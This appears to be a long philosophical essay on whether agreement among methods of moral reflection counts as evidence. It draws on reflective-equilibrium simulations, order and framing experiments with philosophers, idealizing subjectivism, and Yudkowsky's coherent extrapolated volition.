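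Part of the difficulty is that common-sense morality, one of the five views, largely consists of the judgments that philosophers have used to test and amend the other four. If Ruth counts it as a separate source, she may count those judgments once directly and again through each theory that was amended to fit them. Leaving it out doesn't fully solve the problem, because the other theories still reflect those judgments.

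The theories also tend to agree on the questions where Ruth needs the least help. All five condemn torturing someone for fun, but if she is 99% sure that this is wrong, their agreement can raise her confidence by at most one percentage point. They are much more likely to disagree in cases where she is at 50%, such as whether to break a serious promise to do somewhat more good.

Ruth's question falls somewhere between these. She could probably find support in all five views for giving *something* to strangers abroad. A consequentialist might point to the good the money does there, a Kantian to a duty to help people in need, and a virtue ethicist to generosity. But she wanted to know whether strangers count as much as her neighbours, and common-sense morality has usually allowed people to put their own community first.

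## Whether methods of reflection do agree

To find out whether different methods of reflection lead to the same answer, someone has to get people to reflect, because comparing moral theories on paper isn't enough. Ruth has tried three methods on one question, but her results come from only one person.

### An ideal experiment

Suppose researchers recruit a thousand people who have never thought much about whether strangers abroad count as much as neighbours. They randomly assign each person to one of four methods: adjusting principles to cases, learning facts and picturing them vividly, arguing with critics, or choosing principles for giving while imagining that they don't know which country they live in. The assignment is random because, if people picked their own method, those who enjoy arguing might already differ from those who prefer to read. After a few months, an interviewer who doesn't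 know which method each person used asks them what they concluded.

Comparing the groups would not be enough, because two methods can produce similar percentages even when many people would answer differently under each. Suppose 60% say yes after working through cases and 70% say yes after learning facts. The share of people who would give the same answer by both methods could be as high as 90% or as low as 30%. It would be 30% if the 40% who say no after working through cases and the 30% who say no after learning facts were entirely different people, since 70% would then change their answer with the method.

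To narrow this range, each person has to use two methods, some months apart and in random order. Loyalty to the first answer could still affect the second, as it may have done with Ruth. The researchers can check for this by comparing the second answers with those of people who used the same method first. Another group should use one method twice, because some people change their minds even when the method stays the same. The researchers also need to know how often answers would match by chance. If 80% of people say yes by each method, two answers will match 68% of the time even if a person's first answer is unrelated to the second (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

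This design would show whether there is any agreement to explain, though even perfect agreement would leave open the possibility that all the methods share a mistake. Much of the existing research tests only parts of the design. Philosophers have simulated one method from many starting points, and experimenters have varied the order and wording of cases and asked some people to reflect before answering.

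### A model of reflective equilibrium

Unlike a person, a computer can repeat the same reflection as often as we like. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the adjustment of principles to judgments into a formal procedure so that a computer can do this.

In their model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. Arguments link the sentences, so that accepting some of them requires a person to accept or reject others. At each moment, she has *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a set of sentences that serve as her principles. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in ways she has not noticed. Her theory must be fully consistent.

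Three scores measure how good her position is. *Account* is high when what her theory implies matches her commitments. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* is high when she has kept the judgments she started with, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. Her total is a weighted sum,

Z = α(A) × account + α(S) × systematicity + α(F) × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. She first chooses the theory that gives the highest total with her present commitments. Then she chooses the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and she repeats the two steps until nothing changes. If several options tie, she picks one at random.

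Beisbart and colleagues illustrate this with seven sentences, represented by bare symbols. We can read two of them as rival principles about helping people and the other five as verdicts.

| Verdict | If everyone's need counts equally | If a person's own community comes first |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to ignore a famine because it is far away | True | Left open |
| Governments should spend as much to save a life abroad as one at home | True | False |
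| Ruth should pull a local child out of the pond | True | True |
| Ruth may give to a neighbour before a needier stranger | False | True |
| A town should look after its own old people | Left open | True |

Suppose someone accepts all five verdicts and has no view on the principles. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She can't adopt both principles, because they contradict each other. One of the best theories for her combines the community principle with the verdict about famine, which that principle leaves open. This combination scores 0.870, while the community principle alone scores 0.852. Both scores omit faithfulness, which doesn't depend on the theory.

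She now brings her commitments into line with her theory and gives up the verdict about governments. Once everything else fits, a separate principle about famine lowers systematicity more than it improves account, so she drops it, and her score rises from 0.889 to 0.893. In the next step she drops the verdict about famine as well. She ends up believing that her own community comes first, and she no longer has a view on whether distance excuses ignoring a famine.

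But at the first step, another theory also scored 0.870. It combined the principle of equal need with the verdict about old people. If she had randomly chosen that theory instead, she would have ended up believing that everyone's need counts equally and that Ruth may *not* favour her neighbour. So she could have reached either answer to Ruth's question from the same judgments, using the same method. Both end points also have the same score, so she couldn't choose between them by searching more thoroughly.

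Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random starting points on these seven sentences. In 95% of the runs, the person reached a position that no other position could beat, and in three quarters of those, her theory implied exactly what she believed. They also proved that the process always stops, because there are only finitely many positions and the total never falls. But *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an online forum, raises the possibility that a real person who keeps revisiting old arguments will move among several views without ever settling.

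Two people who weigh the scores differently may take different steps, so we can treat them as using different methods. In the four examples that Beisbart and colleagues worked through, a range of weights gave the same results, apart from the random choice in the example above. These methods therefore agreed, but they are closely related, as are most of the 256 variants of reflective equilibrium.

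### Starting from different judgments

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to answer critics who say that people with different starting points will not come to agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting judgments, as if two people were reflecting on the same topic. He counted only the best outcomes, in which the theory implies exactly what the person believes and no other position has a higher total. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one such outcome.

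| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does one starting point lead to just one equilibrium? | In 10,440 of 13,621 cases (77%) |
| If two people each reach just one equilibrium, is it the same one? | In 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |
| Are the two people's views compatible? | 7% of pairs before reflection, 31% after |
| How similar are their views, on a scale from 0 to 1? | 0.46 on average before, 0.57 after |

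Reflection therefore brought people somewhat closer together, but 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible. This happened when the only theories that fitted both people's judgments were very unsystematic, so each person preferred a more systematic theory that ruled out the other's.

The rise from 7% to 31% is partly due to people removing contradictions from their own views. Many of the random starting judgments contained hidden contradictions, and views that contradict themselves can't be compatible with anyone else's. Removing the contradictions makes some pairs of views compatible even if neither person has moved towards the other.

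The sentences in these simulations are also just letters without content, joined by random arguments. The simulated people therefore have no moral truth to discover, yet they agree more after reflecting than before. If Ruth and her brother came to agree more by the same method, that alone would not show that they were getting closer to the truth.

Freivogel thinks the agreement comes from systematicity, because a preference for simple, far-reaching theories leaves people with fewer theories to choose from. His other simulations support this. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57% with a weight of 0.55 on systematicity, but only from 13% to 23% with a weight of 0.10. A preference for simplicity is therefore another influence that two methods can share. Agreement that comes from it is good evidence only if moral truths are simple, which Hayward gives us some reason to doubt.

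Critics have also complained that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible set of starting judgments, 2,186 for each. Typically about 870 of them led to an equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. So the process rules out most combinations of beliefs. Yet for every sentence in all 30 sets, some starting judgments led to accepting it and others led to rejecting it. Ruth wants to know about one sentence, and the method by itself rules out neither answer.

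Freivogel doesn't find this troubling, because people who discover that they have reached very different conclusions should take that as a reason to keep reflecting, and his simulated people never learn what anyone else thinks. Learning this might or might not bring them together, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model community rarely settled on a few shared views. The simulations are also very small. One philosopher's detailed application of the method to a principle of precaution involves well over a hundred elements, which would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ positions. Freivogel expects that so many sentences would produce more ties, and so more ways for the same person to reach different conclusions.

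### The order of the cases

In the simulations, one random choice could change the outcome. The order in which people consider cases can have a similar effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, explains that until the early 2010s, nearly all experiments on such effects tested people without philosophical training. Many philosophers could therefore reply that experts would do better.

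The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this reply. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they showed pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found that order influenced all three groups about equally. They then looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink, and reported the results in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

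The participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. In Drop, he can stop it by pulling a lever that drops someone onto the track through a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

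| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages, divided by how much individual ratings typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People who had just condemned Push tended to judge Switch more harshly, presumably to be consistent. The share of people who gave both cases the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

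Because the order was randomly assigned, at least 21% of people would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The true figure could be higher, because some people may have moved in the opposite direction. These experiments therefore give only a minimum for path dependence, much as comparing groups in the ideal experiment would give only a minimum for disagreement between methods.

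The figures also put an upper limit on how reliable these judgments can be. Suppose the question whether Push and Switch are equally bad has one correct answer for everyone. Averaged over the two orders, about 35% of people rated them the same and 65% did not, so at most about 65% were right. If the correct answer can differ from person to person, the limit is higher. At least 21% of people give different answers in the two orders, and each of them is wrong in one of the two, so average reliability can't be above about 90%.

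Expertise didn't seem to help. Philosophers, including the 40% who said they already held a stable opinion about these problems, were as sensitive to order as other people. Among philosophy professors who specialize in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger effect among specialists could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that they were less affected by order.

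Whether these effects also reach principles matters for the method of adjusting principles to cases. The doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, so it can be used to defend the view that pushing the hiker is worse than diverting the boxcar. In the first experiment, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the second, the effect disappeared, and the figures were 59% and 62%. But the second experiment did show a different effect on principles. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. Accidental factors clearly influence verdicts about cases, but it is much less certain whether they also influence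 people's principles.

### The wording of the facts

When Ruth reads about malaria, she could learn how many children will die without bed nets or how many will live with them. In the second experiment, participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. The first programme will certainly save 200, while the second has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and will otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the wording gave the number of people who would be *saved*, and 79% chose it when the wording gave the number who would *die*. In the comparison group, the figures were 43% and 83%.

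The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, the safe programme really is better under that wording than under the one that counts deaths. But then the wording should affect people's answers in the same way in the second scenario they see. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that after people had seen one wording, their answers to a similar problem with the other wording moved closer to an even split. They also point out that experts probably knew the numbers were meant to be exact. There may be another defence of the answers, but for now it looks as if at least 47% of philosophers would change their choice depending on the description.

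### Being told to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a randomly chosen half of the participants in the second experiment to consider arguments on both sides, and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. This advice should help someone who is about to see a second version of the same case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before they saw the question. Their median time for the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for people without the instructions.

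The instructions changed people's judgments. With them, 39% of people gave their two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% without them. People who had reflected judged Push and especially Drop more harshly, but rated Switch about the same. The instructions did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording, even though the sample was large enough to reveal quite small differences.

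This is a modest version of the ideal experiment, because people were randomly assigned to two ways of thinking about the same question. But the two ways differ mainly in how much people think, and nobody answered in both ways. Given the 54% and the 39%, the share of people who would have given the same answer either way could be anywhere from 7% to 85%, so we don't know whether the two ways mostly agree.

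A method can evidently change people's answers without making those answers any less dependent on accidental influences. If Ruth changes her mind after thinking harder, she may feel that she has got past the influences on her first reaction, but in these cases, at least, that feeling would be a poor guide to whether she had.

### People who reflect more

Other researchers compare people who tend to reflect with people who don't, often using puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but they can find the right answer, 5 cents, if they stop to check. Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (2021) reviews what such tests reveal about philosophical beliefs.

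People who do well on tests of reflection are more likely to be atheists or agnostics and to hold liberal political views. In some studies they also judge moral dilemmas more by consequences. These links would show a kind of agreement if they held for careful thinkers from every background, but Byrd reports that other researchers failed to replicate several of them. The link with religious belief appears only in some countries and some religions, and the link with political views is sometimes stronger in rich, Western democracies. Some studies also connect reflection with judging by duties and rights as well as by consequences. Reflection may therefore lead people to different beliefs depending on where they begin, as it did in Freivogel's simulations.

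These are also mostly correlations. People may be both reflective and irreligious because of their schooling or their friends. Studies that control for education, gender and personality still find that test scores correlate with beliefs about God among people with doctorates in philosophy, so schooling can't be the whole explanation. Experiments that try to make people reflect test the effect of reflection more directly, but their effects on philosophical judgments have often been disappointing, and some have gone in the unexpected direction. One early experiment found some evidence that reflection makes people judge more by consequences, but the participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect became more critical of killing one person to save five.

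Some psychologists and philosophers argue that a belief is probably true if reflective people favour it, since people who do well on these tests are also better at spotting fake news. Byrd replies that nobody has shown how checking a sum about a bat and a ball improves someone's beliefs about ethics. A person may double-check every sum and never question what her parents taught her about right and wrong. We also learn little from the tests about agreement between methods. They measure how readily someone reconsiders her first answer, and Ruth did that with all three of her methods.

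### Longer reflection, and reflection with other people

The participants who took 98 seconds were not doing what Rawls had in mind, or what Gloor imagines in his house by the lake. Someone who spent a year on the boxcar cases would have time to see them in every order and notice that her verdicts had changed. The philosophers with stable opinions had probably thought about the cases for far longer than two minutes, but the experiment recorded their rating of a case on one occasion, and they might have given a different answer in print. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would still not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise that protects people from such effects.

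The participants also answered alone. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used psychological evidence to argue that reflection seldom changes our minds for the better, partly because we often don't know what our beliefs depend on. In one study, shoppers strongly preferred the stockings at the right-hand end of a display, but said they chose them for the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that this evidence concerns people who reflect by themselves, and may not apply when people give each other reasons and answer objections. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith has not shown such discussion to be unreliable.

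The distinction matters for Ruth's debate with her critics. A person cannot tell by introspection alone that she would have answered differently if she had met the cases in another order. But someone who did meet them in another order might give a different answer and ask her to explain the difference.

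## What agreement shows if there is no independent moral truth

Suppose a friend who considered the boxcar cases in a different order disagrees with Ruth, and neither can find a flaw in the other's reasoning. A moral realist will conclude that at least one of them is wrong. An anti-realist may think that no single answer is correct for both of them. Whether Ruth can still learn anything from agreement between methods depends on what the anti-realist thinks she could be right or wrong about.

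### Value as what an idealized self would value

Many anti-realists would say that a person can be right or wrong about her idealized values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith calls this view *idealizing subjectivism* and defines it as the claim that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The attitudes might be desires, commitments or judgments, and the process might give her more information, a more vivid imagination or more time to think.

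The words "and because" distinguish this view from realism. A realist may expect Ruth to care equally about strangers after ideal reflection because she would then see that they count equally. For an idealizing subjectivist, strangers count equally relative to Ruth because she would care about them equally after such reflection. Her brother might not come to care about them equally, in which case they would not count equally relative to him.

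On this view, people can still make mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a robot without consciousness. Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would rather donate it.

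If realism is true, Ruth's question has an answer whether or not her methods agree. But if idealizing subjectivism is true, there may be no fact about which answer is hers when the idealized versions of her disagree. So under idealizing subjectivism, when her methods agree, she learns something about whether she has an answer as well as what it is.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose Ruth starts with a probability of 0.5 that she has a definite answer, with yes and no equally likely, and that each method would then find it with probability 0.9. If she has no definite answer, each method is as likely to end in yes as in no. The probability of three independent yeses is

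0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

if she has an answer, and 0.5³ = 0.125 if she doesn't. Three yeses therefore raise the probability that she has an answer from 0.5 to 0.365/(0.365 + 0.125), or about 0.74, and if she has one, it is almost certainly yes. If one method had given no instead, the probability that she has an answer would have fallen to about 0.26.

The view also changes which shared influences should worry Ruth. If every idealized version of her would still feel pity for people she can picture, an idealizing subjectivist can count that pity as part of her values. The same goes for any attitude that evolution has left in all those versions, which is why Street could use the evolutionary argument against realism without denying that anything has value. But Ruth should still worry about the influence of the friend who lent her the books, because other books might have led her to a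 different answer, and nothing about Ruth makes this friend's choice the right one.

### No privileged procedure

All this assumes that we know what counts as idealizing Ruth. Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, with the goal "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its machinery. We can read the slot to find out what Clippy values, and if we make Clippy cleverer, we can check that the goal is still there. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs. Idealization has to turn that tangle into a set of values, so we can't test a procedure by checking whether it left Ruth's values unchanged.

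One suggestion is that the facts single out a procedure, and the most promising candidate is reflection with full information. This would correct Alfred's mistake about Doggo, but it would not help Giovanni, who believes that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of saving a distant child with the money, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He could learn all the facts about suits and children and still have to decide which belief to give up. Full information may not even lead him to a single set of values, since the values he ends up with could depend on the order in which he learns the facts.

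A fully informed person would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This "galaxy Joe" can say only that the light is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and he admits that it probably isn't conscious. The original Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe would be more likely to know an independent moral truth if there were one, but without one, it is unclear why his preferences should have authority over someone who can't understand them.

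We could ask for other improvements, such as empathy or a calm state of mind, but then we need a reason to prefer, for example, calm judgments to heated ones. We also can't simply borrow our standards from science. If scientists are right to favour simple theories, that is because the truth about nature is often simple. This gives Ruth no reason to favour simple values if there is no independent moral truth for her to find.

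A second suggestion is to use the procedure that Ruth endorses now. But she may be torn about that too, perhaps trusting argument on some days and sympathy on others. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting procedure and is told to use the best one. Even if Ruth clearly preferred one procedure, we would need to explain why that preference should overrule her others. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. We may hope that the second desire wins, but it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should have priority.

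If Ruth's present view about procedures settles the matter, she also can't be wrong about it. This seems too generous, since a slaveholder might have refused to examine his convictions and said that he trusted his own judgment. Carlsmith raises this worry in another essay, but thinks anti-realists have yet to explain what makes such a person's attitudes wrong, or why making them more systematic would lead him to notice the mistake.

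The remaining suggestion is to use the procedure an idealized Ruth would choose, but to do that we must already know how to idealize her. Any stopping point also looks arbitrary. Suppose ten copies of Ruth think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for just as long. We could always ask for a hundred copies, or for a third group to check the second.

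### A bet on convergence, and a fallback

If every sensible procedure led to the same values, Ruth could pick any procedure, and none of this would matter much. Carlsmith considers this hope and notes that it requires both that a given procedure's results stabilize as we add more time and checking, and that different procedures reach roughly the same values.

Whether reflection would lead to agreement is an empirical question about minds, so a definition of value can't answer it. In a discussion below the essay, Carlsmith guesses that a single person's deliberation is fairly sensitive to where it starts, and that different agents would disagree a lot. The experiments on order and wording also suggest this kind of sensitivity, but their participants thought for only minutes, and much longer reflection might give different results.

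He falls back on the idea that idealized selves who disagree about many things may still agree about some. He doubts that many versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks or to making as much helium as possible. If none of them would, then devoting his life to either would be a mistake for him, even if they never agree on what he should do instead. Similarly, people who can't agree on the best voting system can all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

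This may be enough for many of Ruth's decisions. Suppose that some idealized versions of her count a stranger abroad as much as a neighbour, and the others count a stranger half as much. Because they disagree about how much strangers count, her original question would have no definite answer. But all of them would send her money abroad as long as it does twenty times as much good there, so there would still be a definite answer about what to do with her money.

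Carlsmith also doubts that even complete agreement would bind Ruth. A friend was distressed to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and everything in him that led to it. On Carlsmith's version of the view, what Ruth would value after reflection is one more fact about her, and she has to choose how to respond to it. He thinks subjectivists therefore need to be more like existentialists, who hold that people create their values by choosing.

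This goes further than many idealizing subjectivists would like. If Ruth may overrule even a unanimous verdict from her idealized selves, their verdict is advice and no longer determines what is valuable for her. It can still be good advice, particularly if those selves know things she doesn't.

### How the meaning of agreement changes between views

So far we have compared realism with one kind of anti-realism, but there are other possibilities. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, lists six views he finds plausible. He does not say what each would imply for someone in Ruth's position, but we can work it out.

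| Alternative | What agreement between Ruth's methods would show |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share similar preferences because of them | That she is probably close to those facts, if her methods are sensitive to them |
| 2. There are such facts, and most minds can discover them, but the values people end up with are a compromise with their other drives | What her compromise is, without showing which part of it is moral |
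| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn drives, emotions and intuitions into preferences | What her methods lead to, which may still be wrong for her |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection converges | What her real values are |
| 5. There are no facts of either kind, and reflection diverges | That the routes she tried happened to meet, and others probably would not |
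| 6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational | How her psychology works, with no fact about how she ought to respond |

The third alternative is the most difficult for the agreement heuristic. A reply below the list explains that if there are right and wrong ways to work out what one wants, a person could reach equilibrium by a convergent process and still end up with the wrong values for her. Suppose the correct way for Ruth to turn her mixed feelings into preferences gives great weight to loyalty, but each of her methods gives it little. The methods could agree every time she used them, and she would still be wrong. Her mistake would be about how to turn her own feelings into preferences, not about a truth that holds for everyone, and the agreement would not reveal it.

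Ruth's three yeses can help her choose between some of these alternatives. The fourth and fifth differ only in how reflection behaves. In the fifth, the outcome might depend on whether she had a cup of coffee first, so she would have strong evidence against it if she could try enough routes and all of them led to yes. But she could not use agreement among her own methods, however extensive, to distinguish the first alternative from the fourth, because both predict it. She would need to know whether other people agree with her, and preferably whether beings with a quite different evolutionary history do. Even that might not be enough, since one comment below the list suggests that intelligent beings could come to share preferences because similar conditions produced them.

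Carlsmith would separate two questions that the list combines: whether there are any normative facts, and how deliberation turns out, within one person and between people. This seems helpful, because Ruth might learn something about the second by reflecting, or by watching others reflect, while she remains unsure about the first.

### The wager on reflection

Someone who doesn't know whether her methods would converge may be tempted to hold her present views loosely and defer to reflection, as a wager. If the methods would converge, she has a definite answer to discover and risks missing it by acting on her present views. If they would not, all the outcomes have equal standing, so she loses nothing by adopting whichever one she reaches.

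Gloor objects that this works only for people who have not made up their minds. Suppose Ruth's brother has thought carefully about his duties for years, knows the arguments on the other side and is committed to his own town. If different runs of reflection would lead him to different conclusions, he might keep that commitment after one run and lose it after another. He would not regard those outcomes as equally good, because if he lost the commitment, he would have given up something he thinks worth fighting for, for a result that depended a lot on chance.

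The wager's defender might reply that a conviction is worth less if reflection could have led to a different one. Gloor disagrees, using athletic fitness as a comparison. Marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and a runner who knows this can still care about becoming a better marathon runner. In Gloor's view, people find convergence attractive because it would give them principles they feel drawn to when they think as well as they can. The brother already has such principles. If realism were true, other people's failure to share them might show that he had made a mistake, but it need not matter to an anti-realist.

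A calculation shows how the disagreement affects the decision. Let living by the right values be worth 1 to the brother and living by the wrong ones 0. If reflection has a definite answer for him, that answer is right. If it has none, Gloor thinks the brother's present conviction is as good as an answer. The brother thinks he has a 0.6 chance of already holding the definite answer, if there is one, and a 0.5 chance of keeping his conviction if reflection diverges.

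| | If reflection converges | If reflection diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to reflection | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep his conviction | 0.6 | 1 |

If he gives convergence a probability of 0.3, deferring is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and keeping his conviction is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88, so he should keep it. If he raises that probability to 0.8, deferring is worth 0.90 and keeping his conviction only 0.68. The wager assumes that both entries in the last column are the same, which would mean that deferring is never worse. Those entries are roughly the same for someone with no convictions to lose, so Ruth may have been right to keep an open mind at the start even though her brother would be right to refuse.

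Gloor calls a person's values *under-defined* if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't single out one set of values as hers. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, but it becomes a problem if she would have reflected differently had she understood her situation. For example, someone might avoid forming a view on a question because experts disagree and she believes further study will reveal the truth. If she then became an anti-realist, she might wish she had let her own convictions develop instead of waiting.

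When Gloor raised the objection to the wager with him, Carlsmith agreed that greater confidence seems to favour more conservative forms of reflection, which protect some convictions from change. But he could imagine people who are very unsure of their values choosing such forms too, since someone with few convictions might be especially afraid of where an unfamiliar process would take her. He thought conservatism might be reasonable for nearly everyone.

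Conservatism makes the agreement heuristic less informative. If Ruth's brother protects his commitment to the town under every method he tries, every method will lead him to keep it, so their agreement gives him no evidence that it is correct. He can learn something only from agreement on the questions he left open.

### Acting only where wishes agree

Ruth has so far been free to ignore what her idealized selves want, but the stakes are higher if a powerful machine will act on it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first AI far more capable than people should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, then act on those wishes where they agree.

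Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. Working out a volition gets harder when it depends on more than one fact. The AI would have to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together instead of alone.

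Yudkowsky describes two ways in which this prediction can fail to give a clear result. *Spread* means that chance events make the outcome unpredictable, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that his wishes conflict, as when he would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. A third quantity, *distance*, measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. The wish for box B is very close to him, while galaxy Joe's mirrors are far from the original Joe.

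Humanity's wishes are coherent, in Yudkowsky's sense, where many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and without strong opposition. This differs from majority rule because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. In the terms used earlier, low spread is agreement across runs for each person, and coherence also requires agreement among people.

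Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for these volitions to stop the AI than to direct it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

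Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that if every change needed so much agreement, people might be unable to replace the programmers' first version with something better. He therefore came to regard the detailed rules about agreement as possible rules for a good society, which the AI's starting procedure might or might not include.

An early critic objected that spread might be everywhere. Which arguments Ruth comes to trust could depend on her mood or the order in which she hears them, and these small differences could grow as one conclusion led to the next. Yudkowsky accepts that small accidents have large effects, and says that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could change the future of humanity. He also allows that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much, provided people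 end up somewhere good to live.

The rule to act only on agreement deals with part of the objection. If half of Ruth's extrapolated selves think that strangers count as much as neighbours and half do not, the AI should leave that question alone. Critics then ask how much the AI could still act on. It could probably act on some things. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. This is the same sort of agreement as Carlsmith's on bricks, and the AI would learn from it mainly what to avoid.

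Other defenders go further and say that even if each careful method of extrapolating our wishes led to a different future, a future picked at random from these would still be very good, and far better than one full of paperclips. That may be so, but it is a different argument, because it relies on the methods being good and no longer needs them to agree.

### Two arguments of 2025 against expecting convergence

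Yudkowsky himself thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find. More recent writers have asked whether the hope of convergence should guide AI at all.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, the AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) criticize what they call the *axiom of rational convergence*, the claim that rational people who talk for long enough under ideal conditions will arrive at a single ethics. They think that much work on making AI systems ethical assumes this axiom without saying so, and that the axiom is both doubtful and unnecessary. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and aim to help people live together despite it. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to a particular context and community, that communities be able to change those norms, and that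 authority be spread among several bodies.

Their argument concerns agreement among people, so it does not show that Ruth's own methods would disagree with each other. But it does count against inferring one kind of agreement from the other. If Ruth's methods all lead to yes, an AI that serves her whole town cannot assume that the town's answer is also yes.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Convergence and Compromise*. They doubt that people in a rich and technologically advanced society would come to hold correct moral views and be moved to act on them, partly because much of today's agreement concerns things like health and prosperity, which are useful to people with very different ultimate aims. As technology gives people more power to pursue those aims directly, the differences between them may matter more. Moorhouse and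 MacAskill see more hope in bargains between groups that want different things, although a group that can gain by making threats could spoil these bargains.

This point about technology is also a problem for Carlsmith's fallback. Every plausible version of Ruth may agree that a child with malaria should have a bed net, whether she cares most about pleasure, friendship or people's freedom to run their own lives. That agreement is enough to guide her yearly donation. But if these versions had to decide what to do with a galaxy, one might fill it with as much pleasure as possible, and another might think this wasted nearly all of it.

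## Why agreement is only a proxy for improving a mind

Even if all of Ruth's idealized selves agreed about what to do with a galaxy, she might wonder whether agreement was the right thing to look for. She reflects to get better at judging moral questions. She can't see directly whether she has improved, so she checks whether her methods agree.

### A dispute about long reflection

In an early online debate between two readers of Yudkowsky's proposal, one defended long reflection but called coherence only a rule of thumb. By coherence he meant that different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. He said that when we ask what someone would conclude after hearing new arguments, we are thinking about how to improve her mind. Giving her more time to reflect is an obvious way to do that, but one-sided arguments can lead a mind anywhere, so we look for conclusions that many ways of reflecting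 share. We want to improve her mind in the right way, and greater coherence doesn't guarantee that.

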